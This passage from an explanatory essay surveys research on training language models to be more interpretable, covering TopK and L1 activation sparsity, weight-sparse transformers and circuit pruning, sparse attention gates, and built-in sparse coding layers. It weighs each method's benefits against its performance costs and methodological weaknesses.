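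They measured how many different tokens each unit responded to. If p_d is the share of a unit's total activity that comes from token d, the unit's token entropy is −Σ p_d ln p_d, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the activity. Token entropy was about 6 to 7 in the TopK layers, equivalent to a unit responding equally to roughly 400 to 1,100 tokens. In the early layers of ordinary models it was about 9.3 to 9.5, equivalent to roughly 11,000 to 13,000 tokens.

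A unit with low token entropy can still have many meanings. One that responds to 400 unrelated words would have a low score, while one for a broad concept such as French text could have a high score. Even a single word can have several meanings. In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that neurons' responses overlapped more for the same word with different meanings, such as a river "bank" and a lending "bank", than for different words with the same meaning. A neuron for "bank" could therefore look specific on a token measure and polysemantic on a measure of meaning.

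The TopK models also predicted much worse. The table gives results for the 24-layer models. ARC-Easy and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests where random guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Size of vector | Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Ordinary | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| 1,024 | TopK | 14.96 | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| 2,048 | Ordinary | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% |
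| 2,048 | TopK | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% |

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the limit doesn't materially harm performance, and some scores stayed about the same or improved. But ARC-Easy accuracy fell by nearly half at both sizes, and an ordinary 8-layer model had lower perplexity than the 24-layer TopK model of the same width. The compared models weren't matched for loss, so some of the apparent specialization could be because the TopK models learned less.

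The essay *Training for Interpretability* describes a small independent experiment that compared L1 and TopK directly. The models had about 30 million parameters and were trained on TinyStories, with one run per setting. Neurons were scored as more polysemantic the more evenly their activity was spread over different kinds of context.

| Method | Change in polysemanticity | Change in perplexity |
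|---|---|---|
| TopK, keeping 10% of neurons | about −30% | about +0.7 |
| Penalty on the polysemanticity score itself | about −20% | about +0.5 |
| L1 penalty | about −5% | about +3 |
| Penalty on correlation between neurons | about +15% | about +1.5 |

TopK did best, although about 35 percent of its neurons were never active on the validation data. The L1 model still had roughly 60 percent of its neurons active on each input, so the experiment doesn't show how an L1 model as sparse as the TopK model would have done. But the L1 model had already lost more predictive accuracy than the TopK model.

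The penalty on correlated neurons worked as designed, reducing correlations by about 40 percent, but the neurons responded to a wider range of contexts. Two neurons can be uncorrelated while each mixes several concepts, as in the French and quotation example described earlier.

The essay's author inspected 20 neurons per model by hand and found a single clear meaning for 9 in the TopK model and 5 in the ordinary model. That difference could easily be due to chance. SAEs trained on the TopK model needed fewer active features but reconstructed its activity less accurately, so not every measure of legibility improved.

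L1 penalties don't always reduce performance so much. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses one on MLP activity to make models faster and reduce their memory use. At the recommended strength, more than 30 percent of neurons were inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens, with no evident effect on downstream performance. Activity became sparse early in training, after about a billion tokens.

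That result is better than the toy-model researchers predicted, since they expected L1 to greatly reduce the performance of real networks. But sparse activity alone is weak evidence of legibility, because a penalty that turns off a third of the neurons could leave the others with just as many meanings, or more. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), modern language models have many activations close to zero even without a penalty, although their activation functions rarely produce exact zeros.

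### How a penalty can leave two meanings in one neuron

Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity, because it comes from chance at the start of training and isn't needed for a low loss. They show that either an L1 penalty or noise in the neurons' activity can cause it.

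A fuller account of the L1 case, *Incidental polysemanticity*, uses a version of the toy autoencoder with n features and at least as many hidden neurons, m. Each input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The activities are then simply the weights Wᵢ that connect feature i to the hidden neurons, so an L1 penalty on activity is also a penalty on those weights. Leaving out constant factors, training changes Wᵢ at the rate

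(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ), with j ≠ i in the sum

The first term makes the feature's vector grow toward length 1. The second pushes it away from features that point in similar directions. The third, the L1 penalty, shrinks every nonzero weight at the same speed.

At the start, random weights spread each feature thinly over all the neurons. Interference is weak at this stage, so growth and the penalty dominate. A weight grows in proportion to its size but shrinks by a fixed amount, so it survives only if it is larger than

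θ = λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

With λ = 0.01 and ‖Wᵢ‖² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the small weights disappear and the large ones grow, ‖Wᵢ‖² gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises. At ‖Wᵢ‖² = 0.95, the threshold is 0.2, so weights between 0.1 and 0.2 that had been growing start to shrink. This continues until a single neuron represents the feature, which takes training time roughly proportional to 1/λ.

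The winner is usually the neuron that had the largest weight at the start. Two features have the same winner with probability 1/m. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the negative overlap, so both features stay on the neuron, with positive activity for one and negative activity for the other, as in the shared code (1, −1) from earlier.

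With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair ends up sharing a neuron with probability about 1/(2m). The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

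Giving each feature its own neuron would leave the loss, including the penalty, exactly the same, so training does not push the features apart. Moving one feature to a free neuron would also require splitting it between two neurons along the way. For a vector of length 1, an even split raises the L1 penalty from λ to 1.41λ. The penalty that made the features sparse therefore helps keep them on the same neuron.

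The result depends on the features never occurring together. A reader's comment on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if the features did co-occur, because they would then cancel. The researchers replied that the assumption was fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely co-occur, but agreed that the effect of co-occurrence needed testing. This kind of sharing also requires negative activities, which ReLU neurons don't have. Features could still share a ReLU neuron if the surrounding context made clear which one was present.

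In this model, the L1 penalty also lines features up with neurons and usually gives each feature its own neuron, though some features share one by accident. Without the penalty, the network could rotate all its features freely, as in Elhage's basic autoencoder. So the finding shows that L1 doesn't guarantee one meaning per neuron, but not that removing it would make neurons clearer.

Accidental sharing may be easier to fix than superposition caused by a shortage of neurons. The report suggests copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training further, in the hope that each copy would keep one feature. Researchers would first have to know which kind of sharing they had, and they can't tell from a neuron's responses alone. Shi and colleagues note that Lecomte's result comes from simplified settings. Nobody knows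 how much of the polysemanticity in large language models is accidental.

### Rewarding neurons that respond to one class

A developer could also reward specialization directly. Leavitt and Morcos did this in the image-classifier experiments mentioned earlier, where they changed the training loss to

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

Selectivity here is the class selectivity index defined earlier, averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. Training encourages selective units when α is positive and discourages them when it is negative.

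In the network ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs, discouraging selectivity at α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. VGG16 lost about half a point when selectivity fell by a factor of five.

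Encouraging selectivity was far more harmful. ResNet18's accuracy dropped significantly even at the smallest strength tested, α = 0.1, and fell to about 25 percent at α = 5. Most units were still active on at least 80 percent of inputs after accuracy had started to fall, so inactive units alone don't explain the drop.

The networks with low selectivity could have kept the same class information in combinations of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most class-selective linear combinations of units. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty therefore did more than move class selectivity from single units into combinations.

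These results don't mean that legible neurons are bad for performance, because a unit with one clear meaning, like the wheel unit described earlier, can have low class selectivity. A unit that responds equally to all six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 and to none of the four kinds of vehicle scores only 0.29 out of 1. Rewarding class selectivity would push the network to replace it with separate units for cats, dogs, frogs and so on, even in early layers, where edges and textures are useful for many classes. TopK doesn't restrict which concepts neurons represent, which may be why the Sparse Transformer could have readable neurons and still match the loss of an ordinary model, given enough width.

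## Does removing most of the connections reveal readable circuits?

A transformer with almost all of its weights set to zero tends to perform simple tasks with small circuits, and researchers have read a few of these circuits connection by connection. It is less certain that the circuits match what the full network does, because researchers usually find them by deleting the rest of the network, and what remains can work differently from the original.

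A TopK rule limits how many neurons are active at once, but each neuron can still read from every number in the residual stream. If most weights are zero, a neuron has only a few inputs and outputs, so a person can list them and ask what each one does.

### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained their transformers on Python code written by other language models. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. AdamW still updated every weight, including those at zero, so a removed connection could return if an update made its weight one of the largest.

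The limit on connections tightened steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. The networks also had a mild limit on activations, which left about a quarter of them nonzero at each point. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse, so the findings don't come from sparse weights alone.

Spreading a concept out uses up more of the limited connections. Suppose three neurons respond to whether a token is inside a quotation. They need three connections if one number in the residual stream represents that fact, but twelve if the information is spread over four numbers. The limit should also discourage the rotations described earlier, because rotating the residual stream would usually replace many of the zeros in a weight matrix with small nonzero weights.

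### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues divide the network into small parts called nodes. A node is a neuron, a single number in an attention head's query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one number and writes one number is a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

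The search learns an on/off switch for each node. An adjustable number controls each switch, and the node stays on if that number is above zero. A small change to the number usually has no effect, which leaves training with no slope to follow, so the search computes its updates using the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The circuit must use the same nodes for every prompt and every position in the text. Finally, the search adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss. This method found far smaller circuits than ranking nodes by estimated importance.

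Averaged over the 20 Python tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. They were sufficient for the tasks, since the model still reached the target loss with every node outside the circuit held at its average activity. They were also necessary, since performance fell severely when Gao and colleagues held only the circuit's nodes at their averages. In the TopK model from the previous section, by contrast, removing a circuit sometimes barely changed the answer.

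How well a model predicts and how small its circuits are depend on several choices:

| Change | Prediction | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | worse | smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |
| More training text | better | generally larger |

The encouraging result is in the second row. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible positions for them and fewer per neuron, so it can be both more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in late 2026.

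### Two circuits, step by step

Small circuits aren't necessarily understandable, so Gao and colleagues interpreted three of them by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

The simplest one closes strings. The code opens a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

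1. The first MLP layer writes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first number as its key, which makes the final token attend to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second number as its value and copies it to the final token. A positive number makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one makes it predict a single mark.

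The final token's query seemed to be the same whatever the text. To check this, Gao and colleagues fixed it at a constant value over the whole training distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues hope this is few enough that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task. Some of the circuit's nodes have exactly one meaning across all the training text, but others don't.

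A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. Each opening bracket produces a signal, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. The average measures how deeply the list is nested. A second head applies a threshold to it, so the model predicts two closing brackets when the average is high enough.

Because the model averages over the text instead of counting opening brackets, Gao and colleagues could predict its mistakes. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in a ten-token text but only 0.1 in a twenty-token text, the same as one bracket in ten tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, even with the whole network intact, and its errors tracked the strength of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. As predicted, an unmatched opening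 bracket in an earlier comment had the opposite effect, making the model close a flat list with two brackets.

These predictions are better evidence than circuit size because they concern prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. But the explanation covers a small part of what these components do. The six channels in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of the description have another 1,217.

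The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues found this circuit only partly interpretable.

### Circuits that work only after pruning

An independent replication on simple children's stories found serious problems with the search. It used three tasks:

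- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- choosing "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence
- deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop

Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. One contained a node that was positive when the first person was female and negative when that person was male. The node lowered the probability of "him".

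The researcher then ran the pruning search on a nonsense task, in which the "right" next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Learning this rule would not have helped the model in training, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right word more than 95 percent of the time. The nonsense task was only somewhat harder than the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

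Choosing which nodes to delete is a kind of training. Even with 1,000 nodes to choose from, there are about 10⁵⁷ sets of 30, and there may be a set that produces almost any given behavior. A search can also delete important nodes whose effects happen to cancel each other out.

Pruning also changed how the model performed real tasks. In the full model, one attention head found the person's name by attending to it from the last token. The pruned circuit omitted this step because it had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its only remaining value nodes responded to names and almost nothing else.

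Pruning changed what some nodes represented. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The clearest failure came from the task with two people. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him", for Leo. The search used only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

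- use the first person's gender
- use the opposite of the second person's gender

The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender, and only the first rule's answer is right. The full model was right on 89 percent of opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Someone reading one of these circuits would have learned a simple rule that the full model doesn't follow.

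Normalization accounts for part of the problem. Deleting nodes shrinks the vector that reaches the last normalization step, which then scales it back up. A few nodes that each contribute a little to the right answer can therefore have a large effect once the others are gone. When the researcher held the scaling at the full model's values, circuits with the same loss became much larger. The change improved results on same-gender prompts in the larger of two sparse models but worsened them in the smaller one.

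### Separating the search from the training

The replication mostly set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The researcher suspected that using averages would have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The replication's failures therefore apply most directly to a more aggressive search than the original.

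Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. First, a supposedly irrelevant node must be able to take any value it has in ordinary text, not just its average, without harming performance. In early experiments, they found this much harder to satisfy. Second, two values with the same meaning must be interchangeable. They tested a version of this by allowing each node only two values, and performance held up on some tasks but not others.

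The 16-fold difference was measured with this kind of search. It could shrink or grow with a better one, since the flaw might affect one kind of model more than the other. The flaw doesn't make the sparse model harder to read, though, and the replication drew no conclusion against sparse training. One possible improvement is to delete random or deliberately difficult subsets of the outside nodes, so that the search can't depend on one convenient combination.

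Other work on sparse models has also had mixed results with circuits. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of GPT-2 small with about 68 percent of its weights at zero. On two of four tasks, removing the supposed circuit hurt performance roughly as much as expected. On the other two, removing it had almost no effect or slightly improved the model's score. These results may be due more to their method than to sparse weights, because they ranked units by estimated importance, which Gao and colleagues found much less effective than learned switches. Their model was also far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' and had no limit on activity.

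Whether two models appear to share a circuit also depends on how the circuits are extracted and compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs written in Lean, a proof-checking language. They compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads in a dense model with those in a model that had 75 percent of its weights at zero. The overlap was high when they used a fixed rule to break ties between equally ranked heads, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

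Sheng and Fu also report a more favourable result, using some proofs that required a single rule and others that combined several. In a sparse model, they removed the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs but stayed largely intact on the single-rule ones. The extracted circuits therefore included components specific to combining rules, although this doesn't show that the circuits were complete.

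### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested sparse training more directly by studying single weights instead of circuits. They asked whether a short description could predict when a weight matters, across all kinds of text the model was trained on. Studying a circuit for one task can't show this, because the circuit's parts may do other things elsewhere.

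They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at these places and proposed up to 100 descriptions, each written as a short Python test, such as whether the current word is "import" or "from". They then removed the weight everywhere except where the description was true, and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

recovery = 1 − (L_d − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

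L_full is the loss of the full model, L_none is the loss without the weight, and L_d is the loss with the weight restored only where the description holds. A second test restored the weight only where the description was false. If the description is good, restoring the weight should recover most of its effect in the first case and little in the second.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only at positions where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only at all other positions lowers the loss to 2.009, the recovery there is 0.1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if the first recovery was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the description applied to no more than half of all positions. With that limit, a description that matched positions at random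 would recover at most about half the effect.

The study covered four models: Gao's sparse code model, the sparse and dense story models from the replication, and Pythia-70M. In the sparse models, 12 to 31 percent of the nonzero weights had a description that worked on new text. A conference version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones.

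The percentages depend heavily on the method. Switching the language model that wrote the descriptions changed some rates by up to about 30 percentage points. But the sparse models had a higher percentage of interpretable weights than the dense ones with all four language models tested, and at every threshold. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the scoring on ten separate samples of text, 85 to 90 percent of the variation between weights in the sparse models was consistent from sample to sample, compared with 47 percent for Pythia. After they discarded descriptions that had passed by luck, almost no interpretable weights remained in the dense models.

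This is fairly strong evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain, and it doesn't depend on Gao's search. Part of the reason may be that each connection has a larger effect when there are fewer of them. Weights with larger effects were more likely to have a good description, and the effect of a typical weight in a dense model is close to the measurement noise.

Descriptions of single weights can also add detail to a neuron's label. One neuron in Gao's model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its inputs increase its activity for those verbs, while others reduce it for verbs of thought such as "believed". Another input seemed to suppress "would" and "could", but its label failed the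 test, with a recovery of only 0.27.

Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no adequate description. Some may lack one because the Python tests can't easily express meaning or long-range context. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the test could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could look back up to eight tokens. Even a complete set of descriptions would leave out part of the mechanism, because the method shows when a weight matters but not what it computes.

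### Sparse versions of existing models

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, so they don't expect to train a leading model this way. They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They connected the two with modules called bridges, placed before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

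They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, with three goals besides ordinary prediction:

- Each bridge should translate the activations accurately in both directions.
- If the dense model runs up to some block and the sparse model finishes the computation, the result should match the dense model's prediction.
- The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes.

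The second and third goals matter because two models can make the same predictions through different internal computations. If either model can take over from the other at any block, they have to hold equivalent information at each stage. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense blocks. Eight blocks already allow 256 mixtures, so the procedure uses only those that switch between the models once.

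Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. They found a number in the sparse model that encoded the type of quotation mark, and calculated how it would change if a double mark were replaced with a single one. The bridge converted this into a corresponding change in the dense model, and the dense model's probability of predicting a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a number that indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

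This evidence is preliminary, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from two hand-picked numbers, two tasks and one small dense model. The edits show that the bridge found directions in the dense model related to quotation marks and colons, but not that the dense model computes either one by the same steps as the sparse model.

Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix W of an existing network as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so they don't have to train a second model. This adds a row of intermediate units between W's inputs and outputs, and each unit has few connections on either side. Splitting the matrix isn't enough by itself, since circuits needed more connections to perform equally well when the factorizations were exact but had no zeros.

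Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way gave a loss of 3.90. Training the nonzero values further, without adding connections, lowered it to 3.44. The sparse version of GPT-2 trained from scratch had the same number of nonzero weights and a loss of 3.45. The factorized model used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch, though it also benefited from GPT-2's original training. Its circuits passed the necessity test on all four tasks. Yan and colleagues caution that the intermediate units interact and don't always have a single meaning.

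### Sparse attention

Developers can also limit which tokens exchange information. In an ordinary attention head, every token gives some weight to every earlier token, so a researcher can't rule out any of these links. An L1 penalty on these weights wouldn't help, because each token's weights always add up to 1.

*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) solves this by adding a gate to each link. The gate between tokens i and j is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where q and k are the tokens' query and key vectors and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the gate is closed, no information passes. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of open links, which training can reduce.

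They found that a fixed penalty was hard to tune, since a strong one closed every gate. Instead, they minimised the number of links on the condition that the loss stayed at or below a target, τ:

number of links + λ(loss − τ)

Here λ multiplies the loss term, not the penalty. It rises automatically when the loss is above the target, so training prioritizes prediction, and falls when the loss is below the target, so training removes more connections.

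Lei and colleagues used this to predict how objects move. Two billiard balls affect each other when they collide but not when they are far apart, so the right set of links changes from moment to moment. In two simulated settings, they knew the true links and could check the model's links against them. For traffic, they compared the model's links with people's judgments about which vehicles mattered. The table gives the average number of links that would have to be added or removed for the model's set to match the true links or, for traffic, those judgments.

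| Setting | Wrong links, gated | Wrong links, ordinary | Prediction error, gated | Prediction error, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong with altered rules | 1.51 | 6.37 | 8.60 | 8.83 |
| Physics simulation | 1.17 | 6.29 | 246.6 | 265.5 |
| Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The gated models predicted about as well as ordinary transformers, and their connections matched the true links much more closely. Language has no known set of true links to compare against, so this is a useful check that the gates can reveal real dependencies and don't just produce tidy diagrams.

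In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied the gates to two language models that others had already trained. They allowed a small increase in loss, and both models ended within 0.01 of the target.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention links still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

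GPT-2, trained on passages of 64 tokens, was left with fewer than ten links per head in a whole passage. OLMo-7B largely kept its performance on standard tests. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B, each on a single H100 chip.

Circuits became smaller too. Draye and colleagues counted how many attention heads or links were needed to preserve 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals. To continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 in the original. Most of the 9 had a clear pattern, in which each token attended to the letter it had to copy, a fixed distance back.

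The number of heads is more informative than the number of links, since some reduction in links is inevitable after training has removed more than 99 percent of them. The circuit sizes have the same weakness as Gao's, because they come from keeping a few components and freezing the rest. For each model, Draye and colleagues reported results from whichever freezing method gave the smallest circuits.

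Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how one feature influences another. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders to rewrite GPT-2's MLP activity as learned features, then measured which attention heads carried information between those features. In the sparse model, 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90 percent of an influence. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the information from "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original model. Computing a full diagram of these influences took minutes instead of hours.

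The sparse model often relies on different heads and links than the original does. On two tasks, only about 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both models. The overlap between individual links was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they wanted training to reorganize the computation. However, a circuit found in the sparse model may not explain the original, so a developer who wants a readable model would have to use the sparse version.

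## Can a readable layer be trained into a language model?

A developer can train at least part of a language model to compute with a sparse code that researchers can inspect directly. Results so far are mixed. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the code did better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on several tests, but its features were harder to describe. An 8-billion-parameter model has named concepts just before its output, but much of each prediction may not depend on them.

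A network never uses an SAE fitted to it after training, so a feature that helps rebuild the activations may have no effect on what the network does next. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, cite two worrying results from earlier research. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights got automated interpretability scores close to those for trained transformers, and SAEs with random directions or random activity matched properly trained ones on several standard tests.

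The alternative is to put the code inside the network during training. A layer that receives only the code can't act on a feature the code leaves out. The Sparse Transformer does something similar with the neurons inside each MLP. But a feature the network has to use can still have several unrelated meanings, so researchers have to test separately whether the network uses a feature and whether that feature has a single meaning.

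### Training SAEs together with the model

One small experiment used SAEs as a regularizer while training a four-layer version of GPT-2 to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. The model's residual stream had 64 dimensions. The researchers placed an SAE before and after every layer and added the SAEs' losses to the model's prediction loss. They divided each reconstruction error by the size of the activations, because the model could otherwise have reduced the error just by shrinking the activations.

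The model's layers still receive the original activations, so this method encourages a sparse code without forcing the model to use it. After training, the researchers discarded the SAEs and fitted new ones to the finished model. They then replaced each layer's activations with the new SAE's reconstruction, using about 50 active features. At every layer, this raised the loss less than it did in an ordinary model, although the benefit at the third layer was inconsistent across ten pairs of models. The regularized models also predicted slightly better, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting to the small training text.

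Training can make activations easier for an SAE to reconstruct without making them easier to understand, since an SAE could also improve by packing several concepts into one feature. The researchers saw no sign of this, but using 50 active features to describe a vector of only 64 numbers hardly simplifies it.

### Directions that need no storage

Wide codes require many extra parameters in larger models because every layer needs its own dictionary of feature directions. Learned dictionaries would have increased the size of the model that Mack and colleagues trained from 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 billion. Their ParityTransformer instead computes the directions from a fixed rule.

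Each feature has a number, written in binary, and each coordinate of its direction is either +1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Each coordinate uses a chosen subset of the binary digits. It is positive if those digits include an even number of ones and negative otherwise. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first and third digits is positive, while one that uses only the first digit is negative.

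If two directions have opposite signs at D of the d coordinates, their cosine similarity is

1 − 2D/d

so they are orthogonal when they differ at exactly half the coordinates. Mack and colleagues choose the subsets of digits using the theory of error-correcting codes, which also deals with keeping strings of bits far apart. They prove that no two directions overlap by more than 2/√d + 1/d. This is about 0.06 for a vector of 1,024 numbers and 0.04 for one of 2,048. The rule can supply d² directions, or about 4 million for the longer vector.

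The code sits in front of every MLP. In the main version, 48 features are active on each token. Sixteen of these are single coordinates of the incoming vector, and the other 32 come from a set of 32,768 computed directions. To avoid scoring the whole set, the model arranges features in a tree and scores only the children of features that are already active. It then adds up the active directions, each multiplied by its feature's score, rescales the sum to the incoming vector's length, and passes only the result to the MLP.

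The directions are fixed in advance, and training determines which concept the network represents along each one. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any large set of nearly orthogonal directions will lead to interpretable features if the code is sparse. In practice, most directions carry two unrelated concepts, one for positive activity and one for negative, like the shared code (1, −1) in the toy model. The researchers count these as two features, which is reasonable because the sign shows which one is present.

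### Are its features better than an SAE's?

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers of 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Ordinary models of the same sizes reached about the same loss after 2.1 and 3.0 billion tokens, respectively. They estimate that the larger ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train to similar ability. They then fitted SAEs to the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model and compared the SAE features with the ParityTransformer's features at the middle layer.

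Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to identify a property of a text. The ParityTransformer scored 0.80, slightly ahead of two kinds of SAE at 0.79 and 0.77.

The ParityTransformer did much better on feature absorption, with almost none. Absorption happens when a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one covers the same case. For example, if an SAE has a snake feature, its feature for words beginning with S might be inactive on "snake", so describing that feature as "begins with S" would be wrong. The ParityTransformer may avoid this because its directions are fixed, whereas an SAE can tilt its snake direction to include "begins with S" and use one fewer active feature.

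The ParityTransformer scored 0.80 on automated interpretability, lower than the SAEs' 0.86 and 0.89. These scores are the most direct measure of whether someone can describe the features, so the lower result is a real weakness, despite the problems with such scores described earlier.

The researchers tried to steer the models toward 100 simple concepts, such as religion and space. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The best average rating was about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the SAEs, and the ParityTransformer's writing stayed more fluent under strong steering. Both effects were weak, since the rating guide gives 0.5 for very subtle hints of a concept. The researchers steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the ordinary model at one, because each worked best that way. Part of the ParityTransformer's advantage may therefore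 come from how it was steered.

On all three tasks tested, the ParityTransformer also needed fewer feature edits to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she" after the name of an occupation. However, the rules for counting edits favored it. Replacing one active feature with another counted as one edit in the ParityTransformer but two in an SAE, one to remove the old feature and one to add the new one.

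Even when the models were matched for loss, the ParityTransformer had been trained on almost seven times as much text as the ordinary model, which could have affected its features. Also, only the MLPs are guaranteed to use the code. Attention reads the residual stream directly, so it can pass on information that never appears in the code. In early trials, placing the code before attention gave a similar loss but features that were harder to interpret.

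### Choosing the concepts in advance

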